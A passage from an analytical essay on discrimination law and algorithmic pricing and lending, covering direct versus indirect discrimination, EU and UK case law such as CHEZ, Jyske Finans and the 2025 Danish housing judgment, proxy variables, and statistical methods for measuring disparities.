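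This leaves companies with a difficult factual question. The price gap in the shop arose because Roma visitors are concentrated in area A, and the principle applies only if some injustice explains either that concentration or the lack of other shops. A court would need a good deal of history to decide this. *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction* (Eidelson, 2021) separates the worry about compounding injustice from the worry that predictive systems prolong existing patterns of inequality. The second worry concerns the future and depends less on who wronged whom.

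Sophia Moreau's account of discrimination gives another reason to care about such patterns. She argues that apparently neutral arrangements can help keep a group subordinate by suiting the circumstances of a dominant group and treating everybody else's as abnormal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes her idea of "basic goods", which people need to take part in society as equals. Car insurance might qualify where people need a car to get to work. A $6,600 SAT course is a less obvious candidate, although access to universities matters too.

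Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust* that a disadvantage in one benefit isn't unjust if the overall distribution of benefits and burdens is just. He also objects to the use of group averages, because justice is owed to individuals. In the shop example, group averages would obscure that 300 Roma visitors see the lower price and 300 non-Roma visitors see the higher one.

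His remaining argument is that indirect discrimination as such could be unjust only if strict equality were the correct theory of justice, and strict equality seems vulnerable to the "levelling down" objection. If the shop charged €12 in both areas, the gap between Roma and others would vanish, but 300 Roma would pay €2 more and nobody would pay less, so it is hard to see what would have improved.

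These arguments succeed against the claim that every disparity is an injustice, but they are weaker against a law that only requires companies to justify large disparities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tarun Khaitan defends discrimination law on the grounds that its overall point is to reduce the gaps in advantage between social groups. He thinks it may impose duties on companies and the state for this purpose as long as the burden is not excessive. Such a law can apply to a company that did not cause the gap, just as a law on wheelchair access can apply to a shopkeeper who did not cause anyone's disability.

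If hundreds of companies each add a little to a group's disadvantage, any one of them can say that its own contribution makes almost no difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a problem for theories based on cumulative harm, along with the possibility that reducing inequality is the state's job. That seems right about inequality in general, but less convincing about a particular price that a company chose and could change.

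### Could code make intent easier to prove?

Officials and managers who want to discriminate have learned not to put their motives in writing. In a note in the *N.Y.U. Review of Law and Social Change*, Rinehart argued that the Supreme Court had placed an "extraordinary burden" on claimants by requiring them to prove discriminatory purpose when legislators no longer make such motives public.

Using computers to make decisions does not automatically prevent discrimination. Datta and colleagues ran an experiment with simulated web users who declared themselves male or female, and found that Google showed the simulated men more advertisements from a career coaching agency that promised large salaries. The researchers could measure the effect from outside, but the reason for it remained unclear, as Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020) reports in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by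 algorithms and artificial intelligence*.

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) nevertheless argues that algorithms can make discrimination easier to prove. Human decisions are hard to examine because people hide their reasons or don't know them. An employer who rejected a Black applicant can't reliably say what would have happened if the applicant had been white. But an investigator can run an algorithm again with a different input.

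The four researchers distinguish two programs. The "screener" takes the data on one person and produces a score or a decision, while the "trainer" uses past cases to build the screener. People make the choices that matter most when they set up the trainer: which outcome to predict, which inputs to offer and which past cases to use. If these choices are recorded, an investigator can ask why somebody made each one. The researchers stress that this will only work if the law requires companies to keep the records and gives investigators access.

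This is a good objection to the claim that motives are always hard to prove, but it applies to some kinds of intention better than others. A file that contains an ethnicity column, or a deliberate substitute for one, is strong evidence that the company used the characteristic as a reason. A dated internal audit can prove that managers knew of a disparity. The wish to harm a group is less likely to leave evidence. The shop's records would contain two areas, some sales figures and an instruction to maximise profit, and they would look the same whether the manager disliked Roma or had never thought about them.

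The paper is also from 2018, and its clearest examples involve a company that trains a model for one purpose. Many companies now give an application or a customer's letter to a general-purpose language model from another firm. They have no training data to hand over, and the model's objective does not concern loans or prices. An investigator can still vary the text and run the model again, but this measures what the model does rather than any intent behind it.

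Most of the tools that Kleinberg and his co-authors describe work at least as well for showing effects as for showing intent. An investigator who can run a screener on thousands of cases can calculate the disparity directly, and then test whether another outcome or other inputs would reduce it. Kleinberg and his co-authors expect the same records to help with both kinds of claim, and they don't argue for giving up the effects test.

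### Measuring and correcting effects

Effects are easier to measure than motives only if somebody has the data. The shop does not have the data, and the results of the insurance studies were quite different depending on the controls for risk. An effects test therefore has a practical advantage, but a smaller one than people sometimes suggest.

The advantage is clearest when correcting a disparity, because the cost of correction can be calculated without knowing the manager's motives. The shop could close its price gap by charging everyone the same. With the sales figures from the earlier example, its total profit at a single price *p* is (*p* − 4)(10,000 − 612.5*p*), which is highest at about €10.16. The shop would then earn about €23,266, compared with €23,450 under the two prices, so ending the whole disparity would cost it €184, or 0.8% of its profit.

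However, customers in area B, including the 300 Roma who live there, would pay 16 cents more. If demand in the two areas differed more, a single price would cost the shop a larger part of its profit, or might leave it without customers in one area. An insurer that ignored real differences in risk could lose its low-risk customers to competitors. Remedying a measurable effect can therefore be expensive, and whether that expense matters is a question for the defence of objective justification.

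### Is liability without fault unfair?

A company can act carefully and still be liable for indirect discrimination. It might test its system with the best data available and miss a disparity that appears only later. Calling this discrimination seems harsh, because most people take the word as an accusation.

In *Wrongs, group disadvantage, and the legitimacy of indirect discrimination law*, Khaitan and Steel (2018) ask whether liability for indirect discrimination is more like liability for negligence or more like an affirmative action programme. The answer matters for the complaint that this liability is unfair. In negligence, a person who was careless pays for the damage. If indirect discrimination worked the same way, a company that took reasonable care should not be liable. An affirmative action programme does not require anyone to have done wrong, so the question would be whether it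 shares its burdens fairly.

Indirect discrimination seems to have features of both. A claimant need not prove carelessness, but a company with a legitimate aim and proportionate means has a complete defence. Companies are therefore liable only if their practice was not good enough to justify the disadvantage. This partly answers the complaint, since a company that has looked for alternatives and found none can often justify what it does. But a company may still choose a poor practice in good faith, without any information that would have revealed the effect.

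But if the company doesn't bear the loss in such a case, its customers do, and they had even less chance to prevent it. The company chose the system, earns money from it and is the only party that can change it. For these reasons, a rule that makes the company stop seems fair even if nobody there deserves blame, though a rule that punishes it would be much harder to defend.

### Intent in blame and penalties

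Some legislators have treated these as separate decisions. Under section 119 of Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, which applies to claims about goods and services, a court that finds unintentional indirect discrimination must consider other remedies, such as ordering the company to change the practice, before it awards damages. In American employment law, a 1991 statute allows compensatory and punitive damages for intentional discrimination but excludes cases that rest only on disparate impact. A claimant who wins on disparate impact alone can still obtain back pay and a court order against the practice.

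Whether a practice was unlawful can therefore depend on its effects and justification, while what should happen to the company depends partly on intention. The manager who disliked Roma and the one who used their ethnicity as a reason would face a claim for direct discrimination, with almost no defence. The manager who ignored a warning before the launch chose to take the risk and deserves a heavier penalty than someone who was never warned. For the manager who did nothing after the complaint, the date of the complaint matters because an innocent mistake became a decision at that point.

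If knowing about a disparity increases the penalty, a company can still protect itself to some extent by not measuring its disparities, because an audit would create evidence against it. Lower penalties for companies that test their systems and act on the results would reduce this incentive, as would a duty to test.

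## When a proxy counts as direct discrimination

Whether a claim concerns direct or indirect discrimination can decide its outcome, because a company can hardly ever justify direct discrimination on grounds of ethnic origin. A company that prices by area therefore loses its main defence if a court decides that the area was a stand-in for ethnic origin. To settle this question, courts in Europe have asked why somebody chose the criterion and whether it can be separated from the protected characteristic at all.

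### The electricity meters of Gizdova mahala

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) gave the leading judgment on the reason for using a criterion in *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). In 1999 and 2000 the electricity company CHEZ moved the meters of all its customers in Gizdova mahala, a mostly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa, onto concrete pylons, six to seven metres above the ground. In other districts it put them at 1.70 metres, usually on the customer's house or garden wall. CHEZ said it was responding to tampering and illegal connections. Customers who wanted a reading could ask the company in writing to send a vehicle with a lifting platform, or they could pay for a second meter at home.

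Anelia Nikolova ran a grocer's shop in the district. She thought CHEZ was overcharging her and had no practical way to check, so in December 2008 she complained to Bulgaria's anti-discrimination commission. The commission first found indirect discrimination. A court annulled that decision, partly because the commission had not said whom CHEZ treated better. In 2012 the commission found direct discrimination instead, on the ground of Nikolova's "personal situation", meaning the location of her shop. CHEZ appealed again, and the court in Sofia asked the CJEU whether this was direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or neither.

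Nikolova told the CJEU that she was not Roma. She could still rely on the Racial Equality Directive, because it forbids discrimination on certain grounds and does not limit its protection to a particular category of people. Her meter had been placed out of reach because most of her neighbours were Roma, and she suffered the same disadvantage as they did.

On direct discrimination, the CJEU held that what matters is whether CHEZ introduced or kept the practice "for reasons relating to the ethnic origin common to most of the inhabitants". Other reasons may have played a part too, as long as ethnic origin determined the decision. The presence of non-Roma residents did not rule this out. The Court then listed evidence that the Sofia judges could consider:

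- CHEZ used the high pylons only in districts known to be mainly Roma.
- According to the commission, the company had said in other cases that it was mostly Roma who damaged meters and made illegal connections.
- It offered no proof of tampering and called the problem common knowledge.
- It had put every meter in the district out of reach for many years, whether or not the customer had ever tampered with one.

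If this was enough to raise a presumption of discrimination, CHEZ would have to prove that it put the meters on pylons only for objective reasons unrelated to ethnic origin. That might have been difficult. In an account on the blog EU Law Analysis (2015), Nikolova's lawyer reports that another supplier had put meters at normal height in a mainly Roma district some years earlier, and that customers there paid 95% of charges.

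The CJEU also considered what would follow if ethnic origin had not been the reason. A practice is apparently neutral if it relies on factors "different from and not equivalent to the protected characteristic", and a district's record of tampering would be such a factor. Placing the meters on pylons would then be indirect discrimination, even if nobody had acted for ethnic reasons, unless CHEZ could justify it. The Court wanted judges to assess any justification strictly.

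CHEZ's use of the pylons could therefore be direct or indirect discrimination, depending on its reasons. A manager who bore Roma no ill will but assumed that they steal electricity would still have discriminated directly. This test works well enough for decisions that people made, but it is much less helpful when a model selected the criterion and nobody at the company had a reason for that choice.

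### A swimming pool and the pension age

The English case *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990) offers a way around this difficulty. Mr and Mrs James were both 61. Their council let people who had reached state pension age use its swimming pool for free. Women reached that age at 60 and men at 65, so she got in free and he had to pay. The Court of Appeal thought that direct discrimination depended on the council's own reason for the rule, which was to help pensioners. The House of Lords disagreed, though Lord Griffiths dissented. XpertHR's *Sex discrimination* summarises the ruling as holding that motive is irrelevant and that a court simply asks whether someone of the other sex would have been treated differently. Another summary, *Result Decides Discrimination not Motive*, puts more weight on the criterion. It says that pension age was inherently discriminatory, so the judges did not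 need to ask why the council had used it.

Pension age was a poor statistical proxy for sex. At 50 nobody got in free and at 70 everybody did, so guessing visitors' sex from whether they had paid would often have been wrong. The rule separated women from men only between 60 and 64, where it did so perfectly because Parliament had written sex into the definition of pension age. Inherent discrimination of this kind comes from how the criterion is defined, and a high correlation alone doesn't prove it.

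No statute divides people by ethnic origin the way the pension rules divided them by sex, so it is harder to say which criteria are inseparable from ethnic origin.

### Country of birth is not enough

The CJEU took a narrow view in *Jyske Finans A/S v Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2017). Ismar Huskic, a Danish citizen born in Bosnia and Herzegovina, had lived in Denmark since 1993. When he and his partner applied for a car loan, the lender saw his country of birth on his driving licence and asked him for a copy of his passport or residence permit. It asked the same of everyone whose licence showed a birthplace outside the EU and the EFTA countries (such as Norway and Switzerland). His partner, born in Denmark, did not have to send anything. Denmark's Equal Treatment Board awarded him compensation for indirect discrimination. A district court upheld the award but considered the discrimination direct.

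The CJEU held that it was neither. Ethnic origin depends on several factors, including nationality, religion, language, culture and traditions, and no single factor determines it. One also cannot presume that each state has only one ethnic origin. Country of birth therefore has no "direct or inextricable link" with ethnic origin, so using it is not direct discrimination.

This reasoning is defensible, but the Court's treatment of indirect discrimination is much less so. The Court rejected the argument that the rule favoured ethnic Danes, because the rule applied to everybody born outside the EU and EFTA, and it said that a claimant must show a disadvantage for people of a particular ethnic origin. But a neutral criterion can disadvantage an ethnic group without being inseparable from ethnicity, as the Court itself had said two years earlier in the case about the meters. Under the reasoning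 in *Jyske Finans*, a lender was safer if its rule disadvantaged many minorities than if it disadvantaged only one.

### The Danish housing judgment of December 2025

The CJEU returned to the subject on 18 December 2025, in *Slagelse Almennyttige Boligselskab, Afdeling Schackenborgvænge* (2025). Danish law requires public family housing in "transformation areas", formerly called "hard ghetto areas", to shrink to at most 40% of the homes there by 2030, which can involve sales, demolition and the termination of leases. A housing area falls into this category if, for five years, it has met at least two of four criteria on employment, crime, education and income, and more than half of its residents have been "immigrants from non-Western countries and their descendants". In Ringparken, an estate in Slagelse, 55.6% of residents were in the non-Western category. An area where that share is 50% or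 less has no such obligation, even if it meets all four social criteria.

The Danish category combines a person's own birthplace with the parents' birthplace and nationality, and then sorts the countries into Western and non-Western. Australia and New Zealand count as Western. The CJEU repeated that neither birthplace nor nationality is enough by itself to establish ethnic origin, but held that such a combination may rest on ethnic origin even though each of its parts is neutral.

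It doesn't matter that the category covers many ethnic groups, because otherwise a government could escape the directive by discriminating against several at once. In an earlier case, a company director said he would not hire "allochtonen", a Dutch word for people of foreign background, and the Court treated this broad category as one that could refer to ethnic origin. A law's preparatory documents can also be evidence. One Danish text from 2013 described a high concentration of citizens of other ethnic descent as a signal that an area needed attention.

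The Court left it to the Danish court to decide whether the law discriminates. Under the ruling, which FRA's *CJEU Case C-417/23 / Judgment* reproduces in English, the law is direct discrimination "in so far as it is established" that its adoption was based on the ethnic origin of most residents and that everyone in these areas is worse off than people in comparable ones. A greater risk of losing one's home can be enough for the second condition. If the law is not direct discrimination, it may still be indirect discrimination, provided that it particularly disadvantages certain ethnic groups and is disproportionate. Advocate General Ćapeta, who advised the CJEU on the case, had concluded that the law did discriminate directly, according to the Court's press release, *Den danske lovgivning om almene boliger i omdannelsesområder udgør direkte forskelsbehandling* (2025).

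Atrey (2026), in *Addressing Xenophobia in EU Law*, writes that the CJEU was unequivocal that this was direct discrimination. That overstates the ruling, although much of the reasoning points that way. One of Atrey's five criticisms is that the Court blurs the line between direct and indirect discrimination by looking past a rule's wording to the real reason for it, since apparently neutral rules are normally assessed as indirect discrimination. Atrey does not object to this approach in itself, and notes that the Court had already taken it in the electricity meters case. The distinction still holds if direct discrimination means adopting a rule because of ethnic origin and indirect discrimination means adopting one that merely has unequal effects.

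The judgment seems to undermine the part of *Jyske Finans* on indirect discrimination, since the disadvantage "need not necessarily affect only one ethnic origin", in the words of the CJEU press release *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025). It does not overrule *Jyske Finans* on birthplace. The case law also remains unsettled on what ethnic origin is. EU Law Analysis (2026) describes an emerging tension between an objective understanding, based on shared features such as language, and a social one, based on whom the majority treats as different.

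### Can an algorithm discriminate directly?

Most lawyers have treated biased algorithms as a problem of indirect discrimination. In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) call an exclusive focus on indirect discrimination "both normatively undesirable and legally flawed". They accept that indirect discrimination has an important role, but argue that some forms of bias in widely used algorithms might be direct discrimination, even if nobody had a bad motive.

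The argument builds on cases like *James*. The council meant well and never mentioned sex, yet it discriminated directly because its criterion was inseparable from sex. A machine-learning model can arrive at such a criterion by itself. Suppose a recruitment model learns from past hiring decisions to mark down graduates of women-only colleges. The correlation with being female may be weak, because most female applicants went elsewhere, but practically everyone who loses points is a woman, and she loses them for something that only women can have. On this view, the employer can't defend the model by showing that it is accurate, just as the council couldn't defend its pool charges by pointing to the needs of pensioners.

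Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024), in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, turn this into a two-part test. An input, or a combination of inputs, must be able to stand in for the protected characteristic, and the model must use it that way. The second part matters because a large data set nearly always contains enough information to reconstruct people's ethnicity, but a model may not use it.

Campbell and Smith (2022) offer a rival account in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*. They argue that direct discrimination occurs when a decision-maker treats someone adversely and regards that person's protected characteristic as a factor in favour of doing so. A council that simply wants to help pensioners doesn't regard being male as a reason to treat someone adversely. The same is true of an employer who doesn't know what its model has learned, so on this account the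 recruitment model would discriminate only indirectly. The account's advantage is that it keeps the ordinary sense of "direct discrimination" as acting on someone's race or sex. Its drawback is that a company becomes less likely to discriminate directly as it leaves more of a decision to a computer.

There is also the practical objection that a lender that tested its model carefully could still break the law, with almost no defence available, because of a combination of inputs nobody had noticed. This is a good reason to keep the category of inseparable proxies small, but a weaker reason to abolish it, because a company shouldn't be able to get around the ban on pricing by ethnic origin by having a computer infer it from other data.

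### Italian car insurance: the price of being born in Morocco

In Italy the criterion, place of birth, is used openly. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) describes a first audit, with data from 2020, in which Fabris and colleagues entered about 2,000 invented driver profiles into a popular comparison website and collected quotes from nine companies. The quotes for drivers born in Laos were up to €1,000 higher than those for otherwise identical drivers born in Milan.

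Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues repeated the audit in January 2024 with 7,680 queries (*Testing software for non-discrimination*, 2025). They chose Morocco and China as the foreign birthplaces because Moroccan and Chinese citizens form the largest African and Asian communities in Italy. They compared pairs of profiles that differed in only one detail. The table gives the median extra price compared with a driver born in Milan.

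| Born in | Cheapest quote | Average of the five cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Rome | €8 | €2 |
| Naples | €29 | €113 |
| China | €103 | €128 |
| Morocco | €125 | €252 |

When the researchers entered the same profile twice, the two prices were within €5 of each other 98% of the time. None of the pairs comparing a driver born in Morocco with one born in Milan came that close, although in some the driver born in Morocco got the lower price. The audit covers only one website, but it is good evidence that birthplace itself affected the quotes.

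A claim for direct discrimination would still be uncertain. Insurers could cite *Jyske Finans* and point out that Morocco has both Arab and Berber citizens, and that people of any ethnic origin can be born there. They could also point to the higher prices for drivers born in Naples, which suggest that insurers consider birthplace in general and not only foreign birth. To succeed, a claimant would probably need evidence similar to the Danish preparatory documents, such as an internal memo on which nationalities the company considers bad drivers, or a pricing table that groups countries along ethnic lines.

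(A claim based on nationality is a separate matter. Rondina and colleagues say EU law forbids insurers to charge more because of it, but an Italian citizen born in Casablanca would get the higher quote as well.)

A claim of indirect discrimination looks more promising than it did in 2017, because the December 2025 judgment makes it much harder for an insurer to argue that its prices disadvantage too many different groups to count. If that argument failed, the insurer would have to justify its use of birthplace.

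### A near-perfect proxy

In an earlier example, a lender's clerks had approved 40% of Roma applicants and 80% of others. A model given applicants' ethnicity reproduced this 40-point gap, and one given only their area reproduced less than half of it. Suppose the lender removes ethnicity but gives the model dozens of other details, and one combination of them matches 970 of the 1,000 Roma applicants and only 18 of the 9,000 others.

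The clerks approved about 41% of the people with this combination and 80% of those without it. A model that scores applicants accordingly gives Roma an average score of 42% and everybody else 80%, a gap of 38 points. It would be strange if the law banned the 40-point gap outright but let the lender try to justify the 38-point gap because the model inferred ethnicity from other data instead of reading it from a column.

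None of the judgments settles this case. The CJEU's definition of a neutral factor as one "not equivalent to" the protected characteristic supports a finding of direct discrimination. The phrase "direct or inextricable link" supports the opposite conclusion, since 30 Roma avoid the low score, 18 other people receive it, and the pattern may not hold for next year's applicants. A percentage can't resolve the matter either, because it is hard to say why 98% accuracy would make a proxy equivalent to ethnicity but 90% would not.

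A better test is whether the combination predicts anything once ethnicity is known. In this example it doesn't, because the clerks approved 40% of Roma with the combination and 40% of Roma without it. The combination is useful to the model only because it reveals who is Roma, which is a strong reason to treat it like an ethnicity column. If the details were instead income, debts and years in a job, and they predicted default equally well among Roma and among others, the model would be using them for what they reveal about default. Any disadvantage for Roma would then be indirect discrimination, even if the details separated the two groups almost perfectly.

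The lender could run this test only if it knew some applicants' ethnicity. An applicant would find it even harder to discover such a combination, though Kelly-Lyth's training slides for lawyers point to the GDPR's right to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

### A postcode where 70% belong to a minority

In the online shop example, area A is 70% Roma, so it is a far weaker proxy. Three in ten visitors who see the €12 price are not Roma, and three in ten Roma live in area B and see €10. Postcode is clearly separable from ethnic origin, so an argument like the one in *James* would fail.

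The shop may still have discriminated directly even though area A is mixed, because Nikolova's district was mixed too. If the manager raised the price in area A because Roma live there, it doesn't matter whether they make up 70% of the residents or 55%. If the price came from sales tests that ignored who lived where, the discrimination is at most indirect, even in a postcode that is 95% Roma. The percentage is only evidence of why the price was raised. If a company raises its prices in every mainly Roma district and nowhere else, a court may presume discrimination, and the company must then prove that it had other reasons. A shop with complete records of its price tests could probably do so.

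Under the CJEU's test, maintaining a practice is direct discrimination only if the company maintains it for reasons relating to ethnic origin. Keeping the €12 price after a complaint therefore does not automatically turn indirect discrimination into direct discrimination. Profit is a different reason, although a company that keeps the price for profit would then need to justify it.

The answer changes if the model uses the share of minority residents instead of the postcode. A company might buy this figure from a data broker along with average income and crime rates, and it might well improve the model's predictions. Residents would then pay more or less depending on their neighbours' ethnic origin, which is close to what the Danish law did with its 50% threshold. The company could hardly call that criterion neutral, even if the prices were identical to those based on postcodes.

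## Particular disadvantage: measuring and proving it

Even if the shop's area prices are not direct discrimination, a Roma customer can claim indirect discrimination. The claimant must first show that the practice puts Roma at a particular disadvantage and, under Britain's *Equality Act 2010*, that he or she suffered it too. The Racial Equality Directive doesn't specify how large the disadvantage must be or how to measure it. Different measures can make the same price list look almost harmless or extreme.

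### Whom to compare

The comparison should normally cover everyone the practice affects. For the shop that means all 10,000 visitors, including those who left without buying, since a high price also harms people it drives away.

The claimant must also decide how broadly to define the disadvantaged group. The UK Supreme Court case *Essop and others v Home Office (UK Border Agency)* (2017) concerned a test that staff at the Home office, Britain's interior ministry, had to pass before promotion to certain grades. A firm of occupational psychologists compared the pass rates in 2010. It had a detailed ethnic breakdown but combined all non-white candidates into one group because a larger group gives more reliable figures. This group's pass rate was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate.

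Combining groups can also hide a disadvantage. If one minority pays €12, another of the same size pays €8 and everybody else pays €10, the two minorities combined pay an average of €10, the same as everybody else.

### Rates, averages and ratios

Here are three ways to describe the shop's prices:

| | Roma | Others | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price offered | €11.40 | €10.07 | €1.33, or 13%, higher for Roma |
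| Share offered €12 | 70% | 3.3% | 21 times as high for Roma |
| Share offered €10 | 30% | 96.7% | 0.31 times as high for Roma |

All three are correct. The rates show how unevenly the shop distributes its two prices, and the averages show what this costs people. For prices, the average seems the better main measure, because a 21-fold difference in the chance of a higher price hardly matters if that price is only one cent higher. A claimant has to compare rates when the disadvantage is a refused loan or a failed test, because these have no price.

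The same disparity can look large or small depending on whether the ratio compares refusals or approvals. If a bank refuses 5% of minority applicants and 1% of others, the minority's refusal rate is five times as high, but its approval rate is only 4% lower (95% compared with 99%). Each side in a court case will prefer a different ratio, so it is safer to report the rates themselves as well.

### The four-fifths rule

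In 1978, American agencies that enforce employment law adopted a rule of thumb for such ratios. A group's selection rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. The Home Office test, at 40.3%, would have been far below that threshold.

The four-fifths rule is easy to apply but unreliable in small samples. If three of five minority candidates pass a test that 80% of other candidates pass, the ratio of the pass rates is 0.75, below the threshold of 0.8. If one more minority candidate passes, the ratio is 1. In large samples the rule can be too lenient. Pass rates of 42% and 50% give an acceptable ratio of 0.84, but among 10,000 minority candidates, 800 fewer pass than would at the other group's rate.

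The four-fifths rule also works poorly for prices, because the result depends on what one compares. The shop fails if one compares the shares of each group offered the lower price (a ratio of 0.31), but passes if one divides the average price for others by the average for Roma (0.88). In their audit of Illinois car insurers, Huang and Hooker applied the rule to the ratio of average prices, which lets a company charge a minority up to 25% more (1/0.8 = 1.25). One insurer, USAA Casualty, quoted about 9.5% more in minority ZIP codes after controlling for other factors, and would have passed on this limit alone. It failed because Huang and Hooker also required the gap to be less than 5% of the average premium, a threshold from a draft Colorado regulation.

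### Could it be chance?

A difference between two groups may be due to chance, especially if the groups are small. A significance test estimates the probability that chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed. By convention, researchers call a result significant if this probability is below 5%. In the Home Office test, it was 0.1%.

Suppose 50% of one group and 40% of another pass a test. With 200 people in each group, the standard error of the difference is √(0.5 × 0.5/200 + 0.4 × 0.6/200), or about 5 percentage points. The 10-point gap is about twice the standard error, so it is just statistically significant. With 100 people in each group, the standard error is about 7 points and the same gap is not significant. With 20,000 in each group, a one-point gap would be significant.

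A statistically significant result can therefore be trivial, and a result that isn't significant doesn't show that a system is fair. Huang and Hooker propose using equivalence testing, a method from drug regulation, instead. The regulator sets a tolerance, say 5% in either direction. A company passes only if the whole confidence interval (the range of gaps compatible with the data) lies within the tolerance, and fails if the whole interval lies outside it. If the estimated gap is 2% and the interval runs from −2% to 6%, the verdict is "insufficient information". This prevents a company from clearing itself with a small sample, which it can do under an ordinary significance test. The verdict still depends on the choice of tolerance, which Huang and Hooker took from existing regulatory proposals rather than from any estimate of harm to customers.

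### Raw and adjusted disparities

The raw disparity is a simple subtraction:

raw gap = average price for the group − average price for others

For the adjusted disparity, researchers usually fit a regression:

price = constant + β × group + γ × controls + remainder

Here "group" is 1 for members of the group and 0 for everybody else. The adjusted gap, β, is the difference between members and non-members with the same values on the controls. If the regression uses the logarithm of the price, e^β is the ratio of the group's prices to everybody else's. At the Illinois insurer with the largest gap, β was about 0.356, so its prices in minority ZIP codes were 43% higher.

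With area as the control, the regression for the shop comes out as:

price = €10 + €0 × Roma + €2 × area A

The raw gap is €1.33, meaning that Roma pay 13% more on average. The adjusted gap, which compares Roma with their neighbours, is zero. Both figures are correct and come from the same 10,000 visitors, so the shop and the claimant could each truthfully cite the one that supports their case in court.

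### Which controls are legitimate?

The claimant should win this argument. The complaint is about pricing by area, so a comparison within each area removes the practice the court has to assess. Duke Power could have used the same method to show that its diploma rule had no effect on Black workers, by comparing only people with diplomas.

The British courts faced almost the same problem in the case of Naeem, a Muslim prison chaplain, which the Supreme Court decided together with *Essop*. Chaplains' pay rose with length of service. Until 2002 the Prison Service had employed Muslim chaplains only by the hour, because it thought there were too few Muslim prisoners to justify salaries, so none had long salaried service. In April 2011 their average basic pay was £31,847, compared with £33,811 for Christian chaplains. But Muslim and Christian chaplains who had started on the same day and had the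 same appraisals earned the same.

In Naeem v Secretary of State for Justice, an employment tribunal compared the pay of all prison chaplains and found that Muslim chaplains were at a disadvantage. The appeal tribunal excluded everyone hired before 2002 and found no disadvantage. The Supreme Court preferred the wider comparison, but Naeem still lost because the pay scheme was justified.

Some controls are clearly appropriate. If the shop raised all its prices in December and most Roma visitors came that month, part of the price gap would be due to the date rather than the area. Controlling for the date would isolate the effect of the challenged practice.

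Risk is harder to deal with, but it seems better to treat it as a possible justification, which the insurer has to prove. An insurer will say that a fair comparison must be between drivers who are equally likely to claim, and section 23 of the *Equality Act 2010* does require that there be "no material difference" between the circumstances of the cases compared. But if the insurer prices by predicted risk, the prediction is part of the practice being challenged. If only drivers of equal risk could be compared, the claimant would have to disprove the insurer's defence before the insurer had presented it, and would need the insurer's data to do so.

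The raw gap in average prices isn't the right measure for every purpose. If minority drivers and other drivers both pay £400 on average, but minority drivers cost the insurer £250 and the others £300, the raw gap is zero. Only a comparison that adjusts for cost shows that minority drivers get a worse deal.

A control variable may also reflect the discrimination that the researcher is looking for. This was the worry about the insurers' own forecasts in the British study. Before accepting a control, a court could ask who produced it and whether it has been checked against something the company did not decide, such as claims actually paid.

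An auditor with enough possible controls to choose from can probably find a combination that makes a gap disappear or one that makes it grow. Huang and Hooker therefore want auditors to choose the controls, the tolerance and the statistical method before they look at the data.

### Standard errors when an algorithm sets the price

Huang and Hooker's main argument is about the standard error an auditor needs for the adjusted gap after choosing the controls. They show that the usual formula for it is generally wrong when an algorithm sets the prices.

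The usual formula treats each price as the regression's prediction plus random noise of the same typical size everywhere. But most pricing algorithms are deterministic, so the same driver at the same address gets the same quote every time. The remainder in the regression is therefore the part of the company's pricing that the auditor's simpler model fails to reproduce, such as a surcharge for certain territories, rather than random noise. If many minority ZIP codes lie in those territories, the remainders for those ZIP codes will tend to be larger.

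A simple case without controls shows why this matters. Take 100 minority ZIP codes where quotes vary with a standard deviation of $120, and 800 white ones where it is $60. The usual formula pools the two into a single standard deviation of about $69:

usual standard error = 69 × √(1/100 + 1/800) ≈ $7.35

A correct calculation lets each group keep its own:

correct standard error = √(120²/100 + 60²/800) ≈ $12.19

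If the white ZIP codes had the larger variation instead, the two results would be reversed, and the usual formula would overstate the uncertainty. An auditor therefore can't fix the problem by adding a safety margin.

For regressions with controls, Huang and Hooker recommend a formula known as HC3:

variance = (XᵀX)⁻¹ × [Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ rᵢ²/(1 − hᵢ)²] × (XᵀX)⁻¹

X is the table of data on group and controls, xᵢ is the row for observation i, rᵢ is its remainder, and hᵢ measures how unusual the row is. The standard error of β is the square root of the corresponding entry in the result. The formula uses each observation's own remainder, so it doesn't assume that the remainders are all of similar size. Economists have used versions of it since the 1980s for ordinary noisy data, and standard statistics software includes it.

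The only remaining source of chance is which customers or ZIP codes were sampled, so an auditor who had every customer's price would have no sampling error.

In Illinois, the corrected standard errors were between 0.69 and 1.78 times the usual ones. The correction changed none of the conclusions about price gaps, which were large enough to be statistically significant with either set of standard errors.

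The correction made a much bigger difference to a second test, for proxies. The auditor runs one regression without ethnicity and another with it, and checks how far the coefficient on a suspected proxy shifts. A shift suggests that the proxy had been picking up some of the effect of ethnicity. If φ and φ′ are the two coefficients, then:

variance of the shift = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 × Cov(φ, φ′)

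According to Huang and Hooker, standard practice treats the two regressions as independent and so omits the covariance between their coefficients. But both regressions use the same prices, so the covariance is large. Including it made the standard errors 92% smaller on average and raised the number of insurers with a significant shift from none to all 34. At 16 of them, the shift was also larger than 10%, the minimum that Huang and Hooker had chosen as meaningful.

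The statistical point is convincing, but it is less clear what the proxy test detects. The only suspected proxy in the data was the average insurance loss in each ZIP code, the input an insurer has the best reason to use. Huang and Hooker also link the test to indirect discrimination, but the shop is a counterexample. The coefficient on area A is €2 with or without ethnicity in the regression, so the shift is zero and the shop passes, although its prices disadvantage Roma. The test is better suited to finding inputs that matter only because they reveal ethnicity.

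### When nobody has recorded ethnicity

All these calculations need prices for many people and some information about their ethnicity. A claimant usually has neither. Zuiderveen Borgesius describes a bank's website that automatically refuses a customer's loan application. The customer doesn't see why, and can't see how often the bank refuses other people.

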